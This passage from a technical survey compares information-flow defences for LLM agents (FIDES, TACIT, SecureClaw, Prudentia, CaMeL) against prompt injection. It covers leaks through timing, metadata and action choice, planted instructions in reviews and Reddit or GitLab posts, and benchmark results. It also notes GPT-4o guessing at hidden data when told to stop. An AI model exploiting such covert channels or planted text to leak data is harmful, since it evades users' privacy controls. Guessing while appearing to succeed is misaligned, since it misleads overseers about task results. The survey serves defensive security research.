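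One response is to treat everything after the question as secret, as FIDES does with the label on the agent's context. But labels then keep getting stricter until they block harmless work, a problem Sabelfeld and Myers call label creep. In an ordinary program, a compiler can limit this by checking that neither branch of a decision writes anything public, then restoring the old label where the branches rejoin. This doesn't work for a language model's own decisions, because nobody can list the branches.

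### Non-interference and explicit secrecy

Non-interference means that what an observer sees doesn't depend on the secret at all. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the clinic's data that differ only in their secrets, written d₁ ~ d₂, and let O(d) be everything the observer sees when the agent runs on d. The property is

d₁ ~ d₂ ⟹ O(d₁) = O(d₂)

The clinic's agent fails this test because the receptionist sees a log entry when the result is positive and an empty log when it is negative. The reasoning integrity property that Jiang and colleagues proved for PerMIT has a similar form, but it compares runs with different untrusted memories instead of different secrets.

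Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, define a property that covers only direct flows. Take the list of actions from one run and replay exactly those actions on the other version of the data. If g(d) is the data after the replay, the property requires, for every g that a run can produce,

d₁ ~ d₂ ⟹ g(d₁) ~ g(d₂)

The clinic's agent satisfies the property. The actions from a positive run add an entry to the log, and replaying them on a negative record adds the same entry. The actions from a negative run add nothing on either record. The property does not account for the receptionist being able to tell which list of actions the agent chose. If the agent had used a tool that copies the result into the log, the replay would have produced "positive" in one log and "negative" in the other, violating the property.

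An agent can satisfy non-interference and still violate explicit secrecy, so non-interference isn't simply the stricter of the two. For example, an agent could copy the result into the log when the result is negative, and write the word "negative" when the result is positive. The log would always read "negative", so the receptionist would learn nothing from it. But the agent would still violate explicit secrecy, because it copies the secret directly when the result is negative.

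Costa and colleagues prove that label checks like those in FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy. Their proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same context. Real models' output is usually partly random, so a secret in the context could also change how often an agent takes a particular action. An observer would notice this only over many runs.

How much explicit secrecy covers also depends on what counts as data. Costa and colleagues count the data that tools store, and treat the conversation as part of the program's control. Read literally, their definition misses a leak in which the model reads the result and types it into an email, because the replay would keep the typed word fixed and send the same email both times. Although the definition doesn't require it, FIDES would stop that email from going to someone who may not read the result, because it gives everything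 the model writes the label of the model's context.

### Why FIDES settles for the weaker property

Costa and colleagues considered non-interference too restrictive for agents. They argue that to enforce it, the software would essentially have to block every tool that may write something public once any tool may have read something secret. An agent that had fetched a test result couldn't then post the clinic's opening hours, even if the result had stayed in its container. This would remove one of the main advantages of containers. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data in phone apps, don't enforce non-interference either.

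Ignoring indirect flows is a reasonable compromise when the program isn't malicious. Schoepe and colleagues note that it is most dangerous with malicious code, because the attacker can choose which flows to use. FIDES trusts its planning model, so most indirect leaks should be side effects of ordinary work, like the entry in the mail log. SecureClaw and TACIT are designed for agents that may be hostile. Explicit secrecy alone would be a poor goal for them, because a hostile agent could choose its actions to send a signal.

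In *We are Family*, Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld study methods that fall between the two properties by tracking some of the effects of a program's decisions. Tracking more of these effects catches more leaks but also rejects more programs. The clinic could also have the agent email the specialist after every test, with the result sealed in the message. The log would then show only who had taken a test, but the specialist would have to read an email for every negative result.

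### Permitting one leak and no others

The clinic may decide that the receptionist can know who tested positive. Many useful programs need such an exception to non-interference. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, cite a program that reports a company's average salary and one that checks passwords. Non-interference forbids both because their outputs depend on secret data. Even a failed login reveals that the attempted password was wrong.

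A weaker version of non-interference allows a stated release. If r(d) is the information that the clinic has decided to release, the property becomes

d₁ ~ d₂ and r(d₁) = r(d₂) ⟹ O(d₁) = O(d₂)

Suppose a lab reports a number and counts anything above 5 as positive, and r(d) is only "positive" or "negative". Readings of 6 and 9 must then leave identical log entries. The original agent passes this test, but an agent that emailed the specialist sooner for higher readings would fail, because the times in the log would reveal more than the clinic had agreed to. The bound that Ma and Schmid prove for SecureClaw's planning summaries is similar, with the summary as the permitted release.

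A release policy needs to specify more than what may leave. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may log up to four digits of a credit card number per purchase. If an attacker can choose which four, several purchases reveal the whole number. They therefore sort release policies by four questions, which the table applies to the clinic.

| Question | A possible rule | What could happen without it |
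|---|---|---|
| What may leave? | Positive or negative, without the reading | The email includes the full lab report |
| Who controls the release? | The doctor who ordered the test | Injected text decides which patient the agent asks about |
| Where may it happen? | Only in the referral tool | The agent mentions the result in a group chat |
| When may it happen? | After the lab confirms the result | A preliminary result goes out and turns out to be wrong |

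Sabelfeld and Sands also argue that a permitted release must not hide other leaks. This is a practical risk with agents, because once a clinic expects its logs to reveal some information about test results, its staff may not notice when they start to reveal more.

### How close TACIT comes to non-interference

TACIT's pure functions block direct flows of sealed data. Its programs also can't branch on a sealed value, which blocks indirect flows through the agent's choice of actions. This prevents the leak through the mail log, but it also prevents the task, because the agent can't send an email only when the result is positive.

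Odersky and colleagues make a good argument that the absence of capabilities in pure functions "guarantees non-interference". But their paper does not cover timing and termination, so a function passed to `map` can still leak a bit of information by running longer for some contents than for others.

The two statements are compatible only if the observer can't see how long a program takes. Sabelfeld and Myers describe several versions of non-interference, which differ in when two runs look the same to the observer:

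| Version | Two runs look the same if |
|---|---|
| Ignores termination | Their public outputs match, or at least one run never finishes |
| Includes termination | Both finish with matching outputs, or neither finishes |
| Includes timing | They also take the same number of steps |

The remark about TACIT fits only the version that ignores termination, because the agent waits for the server's reply and can tell whether its program finished and roughly how long it took. The remark is plausible for the text that a program returns, though the proof about safe mode is missing, but it is too broad to cover everything a hostile agent can observe. A leak of one bit per program can also add up over many programs, as it does with repeated yes/no questions.

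Timing can leak information even without a hostile function. A language model usually takes longer to write a longer reply, so an agent that asks TACIT's trusted model to summarise a sealed contract may be able to roughly estimate the summary's length from the delay.

### What it costs to hide time

Methods for closing these leaks have existed for decades, but they restrict or slow down programs. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a type system by Volpano and Smith that forbids any loop whose condition depends on a secret, and any loop inside a branch that depends on one. This prevents a program from revealing a secret by running forever. It would also rule out an ordinary loop that removes spaces from the end of a sealed key, because the number of steps depends on the key.

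Agat's method for hiding timing adds a dummy copy of each branch to the other. If the branch for a positive result takes 3 milliseconds and the branch for a negative one takes 1, both take about 4 after the change. Later work showed that programs can sort and search secret data this way with little loss of efficiency. But two branches with the same number of steps can still take different times. A step runs faster if an earlier one in its branch has already loaded the value it needs into the processor's cache, a small fast memory.

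Agents also wait for models and remote services, so their delays can be much longer. Trusted software could hold every reply until a fixed time had passed, and return a sealed failure if the work wasn't finished. This would hide both slow programs and programs that never finish. But the fixed time would have to cover the slowest legitimate job, so if jobs take between one and thirty seconds, the agent would wait thirty seconds for each.

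Whether this is worth doing depends on who can observe the agent. The company that hosts the model sees the time of every request, while someone who receives one email from the agent sees very little. Costa and colleagues exclude both timing and the length of network messages from their model. Encryption usually doesn't hide that length.

### Names, sizes and error messages

The information around a container can reveal sensitive facts even if nobody can read its contents. In FIDES, a variable name such as #get_biopsy_0.result would reveal to the model, and to the company that hosts it, that the patient had a biopsy. Neutral names would avoid this but make it harder for the model to choose the right variable.

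Ma and Schmid list what SecureClaw reveals when the agent receives only a reference ID and no summary: the ID, basic information about the type of data, the expiry time, whether the policy allowed a request, and any suggestions that come with a refusal. They prove that, apart from a lucky guess at an ID, the agent learns nothing else about the sealed value. But each item is harmless only if it doesn't vary with that value. If a company gave records about serious illnesses a shorter expiry time, the agent could tell which records were about serious illnesses. If a rule blocked payments above $10,000, a refusal would show that a sealed amount was above the limit.

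SecureClaw builds its refusals from a fixed set of templates, which give a general type of action, a reason code and a safe next step. If the agent received a tool's own error message instead, that message could repeat the sealed value, as in "no account found for" followed by the name. TACIT also avoids this problem. Its compiler produces errors before the program runs, so they can't depend on the contents, and an error inside `map` stays sealed. TACIT's redacted text is the same for a short password and a long contract, so it doesn't reveal the length of the contents.

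SecureClaw's planning summaries reveal more about size. They mark where the gateway has cut a text or list, so the agent can tell that the original was longer than the limit. Identifiers with unusual spelling can also escape replacement. Ma and Schmid tested three pairs of records with ambiguously malformed identifiers, and the summaries differed within every pair.

The choice of what to seal can reveal the contents. If a clinic seals only positive results, the agent can tell that any sealed result is positive. The clinic can avoid this by sealing every result. Sabelfeld and Myers warn more generally that labels computed while a program runs create another channel for information.

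Leaks through nearby text are harder to prevent. Sealing a biopsy result does little to hide the diagnosis if the model can still read a calendar that shows the patient's first chemotherapy appointment. The user's request may also contain the secret. FIDES treats user messages as public by default, so if a doctor types "The biopsy was positive, find a specialist", the diagnosis enters the context without restriction. A developer can choose a stricter label, but the model will still read the message. To protect a fact completely, someone would have to find every other piece of text from which a reader could infer it.

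### Leaks in the final answer

Agents can work by passing reference IDs to each other, but a user who asks about an invoice needs more than "INV_42". The final answer usually has to contain real information, so it is a likely place for leaks. In SecureClaw's tests on AgentLeak, 15 of the 16 scenarios that still leaked did so in the final answer.

Ma and Schmid scored the agent's own text, before any software replaced tokens with real values, so the information in the 15 leaks had probably reached the agent in readable form. It could have been in a planning summary, in a field that the gateway hadn't sealed, or in the task itself, and Ma and Schmid don't claim that all 15 leaks had the same cause. Nothing leaked in the earlier runs in which the gateway sealed every protected field, so missed fields could plausibly explain some of the 15. But those runs used a different test for leaks, so the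 comparison is inconclusive.

The test conditions may also have let through answers that a person would have stopped. The benchmark ran without a user, so the software automatically confirmed the release of every final answer, though it couldn't override a refusal by the policy engine. Ma and Schmid had no matching run without automatic confirmation, so nobody knows how many leaks a careful user would have caught.

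FIDES normally applies its policy only to tool calls, so it doesn't check final answers. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user and requests to the model as actions without consequences. This is fine for a private assistant whose user may read everything the agent has read, but unsafe in a group chat, where some members may not have the same access. Costa and colleagues say that a developer can check the planner's actions earlier in such cases, which would include replies. The software would then need a list of who can read the chat, as it does before sending a message through a tool.

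## How sealed data affects task completion

How much sealing data lowers task completion depends on how many tasks require the agent to learn something about the contents, and on how well the model works with data it can't see.

### Tasks that depend on the data

Costa and colleagues define a task by the user's request, the available tools, and the set D of states that the stored data might be in. For each state d, let S(d) contain every sequence of tool calls, ending in a reply to the user, that would complete the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

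⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

If no sequence works in every state, the task is data-dependent.

Sending three emails to Slack is data-independent, because the same two calls work whatever the emails contain. One of AgentDojo's travel tasks is data-dependent, because the user asks the agent to check the reviews of a Paris hotel, Le Marais Boutique, and book a room if the rating is above 4. A correct sequence of calls includes a booking if the rating is 4.5 but not if it is 3.5.

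An agent that can only pass variables can't reliably do the hotel task. It sees the same variable name whether the rating is 4.5 or 3.5, so its context is identical in both cases, and whatever it does will be wrong for one of them. The exception is when the visible structure reveals the answer, as the empty list did in the earlier Slack example.

FIDES can complete the hotel task with its quarantined model. In a run that Costa and colleagues report, the agent used this model to summarize the reviews and to give a yes/no answer about the rating. The agent opened only the answer, which was "true", and booked the room. Its reply to the user included the summary as a variable that the agent had never read.

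Summarising emails and posting the summary is also data-independent, even though a model has to read the emails. The table shows how the 97 AgentDojo tasks divide.

| What the task needs | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing variables is enough | 19 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 26 |
| A quarantined model must read text, but the calls stay the same | 19 | 18 | 6 | 8 | 51 |
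| The right calls depend on the data | 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 20 |

Variables alone should therefore be enough for 27% of the tasks, and variables plus a quarantined model for 79%. A company's mix of work could be very different.

### FIDES with and without its policy checks

Costa and colleagues compared an ordinary agent, the variable passing planner, and FIDES on these tasks. They ran each with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, and with the policy checks on and off. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four settings.

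| Agent | GPT-4o, checks off | GPT-4o, checks on | o1, checks off | o1, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 84.3 | 41.9 | 84.0 | 44.4 |
| Variable passing only | 46.5 | 45.9 | 18.1 | 20.2 |
| FIDES | 60.6 | 50.0 | 77.6 | 60.8 |

With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1. With the checks off, hiding data can only hinder the agent. The loss was 6.3 points with o1, the figure Costa and colleagues give, and 23.7 points with GPT-4o.

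FIDES completes fewer tasks than the ordinary agent for two reasons. The model may mishandle the variables, which accounts for the gap between the two agents when the policy checks are off. The policy may also block a step that the task needs, which accounts for the further drop when the checks are on. With o1 instead of GPT-4o, the first loss nearly disappeared, but the second grew from about 11 points to 17. This increase makes sense because the policy can only cause a task to fail if the model would otherwise have completed it.

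GPT-4o's mistakes were often basic. It confused variable names, or listed all the Slack channels when the user had already named the right one, which needlessly brought untrusted data into its context. It also used the quarantined model inconsistently, even though it could write good questions for that model.

GPT-4o also guessed in the variable-passing tests. No travel task can be done by passing variables alone, yet GPT-4o completed 43% of them that way, for example by guessing which hotel had good reviews. Gaps in the benchmark's scoring explain some of the other completions. o1 completed only 2%, probably because it followed more closely the instruction to stop if it needed to see hidden data. A high success rate with hidden data can therefore be a sign that the agent is guessing when it should stop.

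FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent in one setting, the travel tasks. With GPT-4o and the checks on, the ordinary agent completed 73% of them and FIDES 41%. Many travel tasks use tools that the policy allows even after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no confidential data leaks. In those tasks, reading the reviews didn't block the ordinary agent, while FIDES had the extra work of handling variables. The gap was smaller with o1, where the ordinary agent completed 75% and FIDES 68%. Hiding data helps most where reading it would block a later step, as in the Slack tasks, where the checks cut the ordinary agent's success with GPT-4o from 93.3% to 20.0%.

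With policy checks on, FIDES with GPT-4o completed about 50% of the tasks during attacks, compared with 39% for the ordinary agent. When the policy blocks a call, the software notifies the agent, which can then try something else.

### Counting the approvals as well

Instead of blocking an action, a system can ask a person to approve it. Researchers typically compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one that acts freely. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because real products often ask for approval before important actions. They therefore measure how much approval each agent needs.

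Their first measure, which they call HITL load (for "human in the loop"), is the total number of times a person would have to step in, added up over the tasks that the agent completes. The second is the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most k interventions per task. For n tasks, where vᵢ is the number of interventions in task i,

TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with vᵢ ≤ k) / n

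TCR@0 is the share of tasks completed with no human help. TCR@∞ is the ordinary success rate, assuming a person approves every legitimate request.

Kolluri and colleagues ran Prudentia, FIDES and two simpler agents on AgentDojo five times with each model. All four agents could ask for approval. This table compares Prudentia with FIDES.

| Model | Completed, FIDES | Completed, Prudentia | Approval load, FIDES | Approval load, Prudentia |
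|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 61.4% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 64.3% | 69.8% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 75.7% | 73.2% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 80.0% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

With o4-mini, Prudentia roughly halved the approvals but completed slightly fewer tasks, a difference smaller than the normal variation between runs. With GPT-5, Prudentia needed help about once in every eleven completed tasks, while FIDES needed it about once in every two.

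The load can be misleading on its own, because it leaves out failed tasks. FIDES had a very low load with GPT-4o partly because it completed so few tasks. The share completed without any human help avoids this problem:

| Model | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 24.3% | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
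| o4-mini | 32.8% | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

The ordinary agent does badly here because it needs approval for every important action. Label checks let it skip approvals that are unnecessary under the policy, and FIDES and Prudentia avoid more approvals by keeping the context trusted. Prudentia beat FIDES with the three reasoning models but not with GPT-4o, which seems to have handled poorly the extra choices about when to open data and when to ask for an endorsement.

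Prudentia's result with GPT-5 is close to 79%, the share of AgentDojo tasks that are data-independent. This suggests that GPT-5 loses few tasks by mishandling variables. The 79% isn't a strict upper limit, though, because an agent can also complete some data-dependent tasks unaided if it needs no restricted action after reading the data.

Some of the approvals the policy makes unnecessary could still be useful, because label checks don't catch an agent that has misunderstood the user.

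Prudentia also uses more computing. With GPT-4o, it cost an estimated 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task depending on the setting, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the ordinary agent with label checks. Much of the extra cost comes from long instructions and from the planning step before the agent opens a variable. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce this cost, but a few cents is still cheap if it saves a person from reviewing an action.

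#### Browsing with hidden posts

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated copies of the discussion site Reddit and the software project site GitLab. The user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and an attacker has planted instructions in a post or an issue. The benchmark combines 21 attacker goals with the two user tasks and two ways of planting the instructions, for a total of 84 cases.

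The software describes each web page to the agent as structured text. Prudentia receives the site's own buttons and text boxes but gets a variable in place of anything a user wrote, so it can find the upvote button without reading the post.

Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. With o3-mini on Reddit, for example, Prudentia completed 58.3% of tasks and the ordinary agent completed 25.0%, because the planted instructions often distracted the ordinary agent. Prudentia needed no approvals, and no attack succeeded against it with any of four models. The ordinary agent strayed from its task in 15% to 29% of the GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of the Reddit cases, depending on the model.

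WASP is close to an ideal case for sealed data because both user tasks are data-independent, so the agent never has to open anything. Upvoting only the helpful answers would be a much harder test, since that task depends on what the answers say.

### CaMeL's plan-first design

Another way to handle decisions is to write them into a program before any data arrives. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, works this way. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe its main parts:

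1. **A privileged model** reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. **An interpreter** runs the program. It tags every value with where it came from and who may receive it.
3. **A quarantined model** extracts facts from untrusted text and has to return them in a fixed format.
4. **A policy function** for each tool checks the tags on the arguments before the tool runs.

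CaMeL calls its tags capabilities, but unlike the capabilities in TACIT, they describe data, and the interpreter checks them as the program runs.

A fixed program can solve some data-dependent tasks. For the hotel task, the privileged model can write a program that extracts the rating and books the room if the number is above 4. The program covers both outcomes, so the model doesn't need to see the rating. This doesn't work if the user asks the agent to complete whatever tasks are due today in a to-do app, because the privileged model can't write calls for tasks it doesn't know about. Kolluri and colleagues contrast this approach with FIDES, which can open the list and make a new plan but taints its context by doing so.

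According to Odersky and colleagues, CaMeL's version of Python also doesn't let the privileged model define its own functions, because tracking data through arbitrary functions would be much harder. They note that the tags disappear once a value enters the model's conversation as ordinary text, which could matter when a user asks follow-up questions.

Using two models takes time. Based on GPT-4's speed, Tallam and Miller estimate that reviewing ten emails could take more than ten seconds if the quarantined model handles each one separately. To save time, they suggest combining the emails into one request, reusing plans for common tasks, and using ordinary code to read structured data.

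Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, also report that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. They don't name the model, and they cite an unrelated paper on data poisoning for the figure, so this isn't strong evidence. Odersky and colleagues compare CaMeL with TACIT using a more detailed breakdown from CaMeL's own paper.

### TACIT's programs compared with tool calls

TACIT also requires the agent to write programs using a language feature that models have rarely seen in training. Odersky and colleagues tested whether this makes agents less capable by running the same models with ordinary tool calls and with TACIT.

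The researchers used two benchmarks. In τ²-bench, the agent acts as a customer-service representative for an airline or a shop and handles requests such as changing a flight or returning an order. SWE-bench Lite has 300 real software problems from GitHub, which the agent must fix by changing the code. The τ²-bench figures are averages over ten runs.

| Model and test | Ordinary tool calls | TACIT |
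|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, retail | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, retail | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, retail | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |

TACIT did slightly better in all six customer-service comparisons. Odersky and colleagues suggest that structured results and the compiler's error messages helped the models. But letting an agent combine several calls in one program might help in any language, and they didn't test a version without the type checks. On SWE-bench Lite, TACIT solved five fewer problems out of 300. The researchers think this may be because the agent relies on shell commands, which are less natural to write through TACIT.

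Errors caught by the compiler caused little delay. In the customer-service tests, between 0.3% and 7.9% of programs needed retries, usually one or two. Common mistakes included mishandled missing values and unescaped dollar signs in text.

These results show that writing typed programs reduces task completion little, if at all. They don't measure the effect of hiding data, because in the published examples the customer-service tools return reservations and flights as ordinary values that the agent can read. The earlier safety benchmark, where both models completed at least 90% of the tasks with sealed secrets, is better evidence of that effect.

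### TACIT and CaMeL on AgentDojo

Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini at high reasoning effort, and compared its task success with CaMeL's published figures for the same models. Their table shows large differences, some favoring TACIT and others favoring CaMeL, although they describe the results as comparable.

| Setting | CaMeL, Gemini | TACIT, Gemini | CaMeL, o4-mini | TACIT, o4-mini |
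|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.94% | 62.5% | 59.03% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.54% | 81.4% | 52.86% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.00% | 68.6% | 47.62% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.29% | 74.3% | 68.57% |

With o4-mini, CaMeL completed more tasks than TACIT in every setting, with the largest lead, 28.5 points, on workspace tasks. With Gemini, the results were close except on Slack, where CaMeL led by 8.6 points, and travel, where TACIT led by almost 63. CaMeL completed 74.3% of travel tasks with o4-mini, so its design doesn't make them impossible. Something specific to Gemini must have gone wrong, but Odersky and colleagues don't explain what. Without the Gemini travel result, there would be little reason to think that TACIT completes more tasks than CaMeL.

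The percentages seem to measure success under attack. TACIT's 64.29% on travel, for example, matches 90 of the 140 attacked trials, but no whole number of the 20 travel tasks would give that percentage.

The benchmark counted one successful attack against each system. In TACIT's case, the user asked for a booking at one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in its reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its reply. The benchmark counted this as a success because the reply contained the other hotel's name. Such a quotation could still mislead a user, but the attacker didn't control the booking.

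### SecureClaw after a refusal

Ma and Schmid measured how SecureClaw affects task completion by running it and several other defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed for the 97 ordinary tasks and for the 629 trials that included an attack.

| System | Without an attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.10% | 47.22% |
| IPIGuard | 64.95% | 51.99% |
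| DRIFT | 59.79% | 52.78% |
| Faramesh | 60.82% | 47.69% |
| SecureClaw | 60.82% | 56.60% |

SecureClaw completed nine fewer tasks than the unprotected agent when there was no attack, but under attack it completed the most tasks of any system in the table. A company's choice therefore depends partly on how often it expects attacks and how much damage one could do.

Faramesh, which checks actions but doesn't hide any data, lost as many ordinary tasks as SecureClaw. Sealing may therefore account for only part of SecureClaw's loss, and the approval rules for the rest. Ma and Schmid expect their proposed improvements to permissions and summaries to recover some of these tasks.

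A refusal doesn't have to end the task, because SecureClaw can suggest a safe next step, such as saving a message as a draft and asking the user to confirm it. Ma and Schmid tested the value of these suggestions by switching them off:

| Test | Completed without suggestions | Completed with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks from Agent Security Bench | 70.0% | 86.0% |
| 30 tasks in the style of AgentLeak | 40.0% | 66.7% |

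No attack succeeded in either test, with or without the suggestions. With them, the share of Agent Security Bench tasks that ended in a refusal fell from 30% to 8%. On AgentLeak, agents took one extra tool step for every three tasks. The gain was eight tasks in each test, so its size is uncertain, but both tests improved with very little extra work.

These suggestions, which Ma and Schmid credit for SecureClaw's high task success after blocked attacks, can't be the whole explanation. On all 2,000 cases of Agent Security Bench, Faramesh also blocked every attack but completed only 3.7% of the user's tasks, compared with 88.9% for SecureClaw. In the smaller test, SecureClaw still completed 70% without suggestions. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the rules each system used or how it was connected to the benchmark.

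### Which results can be compared

Most of the comparisons above use the same model and test setup for both sides. The comparison between TACIT and CaMeL does not.

| Comparison | Same model | Same test setup |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES and the ordinary agent | Yes | Yes |
| Prudentia and FIDES | Yes | Yes |
| TACIT and ordinary tool calls | Yes | Yes |
| TACIT and CaMeL | Yes | No, CaMeL's figures come from its own paper |
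| SecureClaw and no defence | Yes | Yes |
| FIDES, TACIT and SecureClaw | No | No |

The same agent can score differently in two papers. An unprotected GPT-4o completed about 82% of AgentDojo's tasks in Costa and colleagues' tests, counting every task equally, and 72.2% in Kolluri and colleagues' tests. The two teams overlap, and a change in the benchmark or the model might explain the difference. FIDES scored almost the same in both papers, at about 52% and 50.3% without human help. It therefore appears to lower task completion by about 30 percentage points in the first paper and 22 in the second, mainly because the unprotected agent did better in the first. Ranking all these systems by their published percentages would be unreliable.

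The newest model in the Prudentia tests was GPT-5, from 2025, and none of the AgentDojo results here comes from a model released in late 2026. Ma and Schmid ran SecureClaw with five other models on Agent Security Bench, where it completed between 83.6% and 94.2% of the tasks, but that benchmark mainly tests resistance to attacks. If the trend from GPT-4o to GPT-5 has continued, current models should fail even fewer tasks by mishandling variables. Better models won't prevent failures caused by the rules themselves, such as the banking payments that FIDES blocks.
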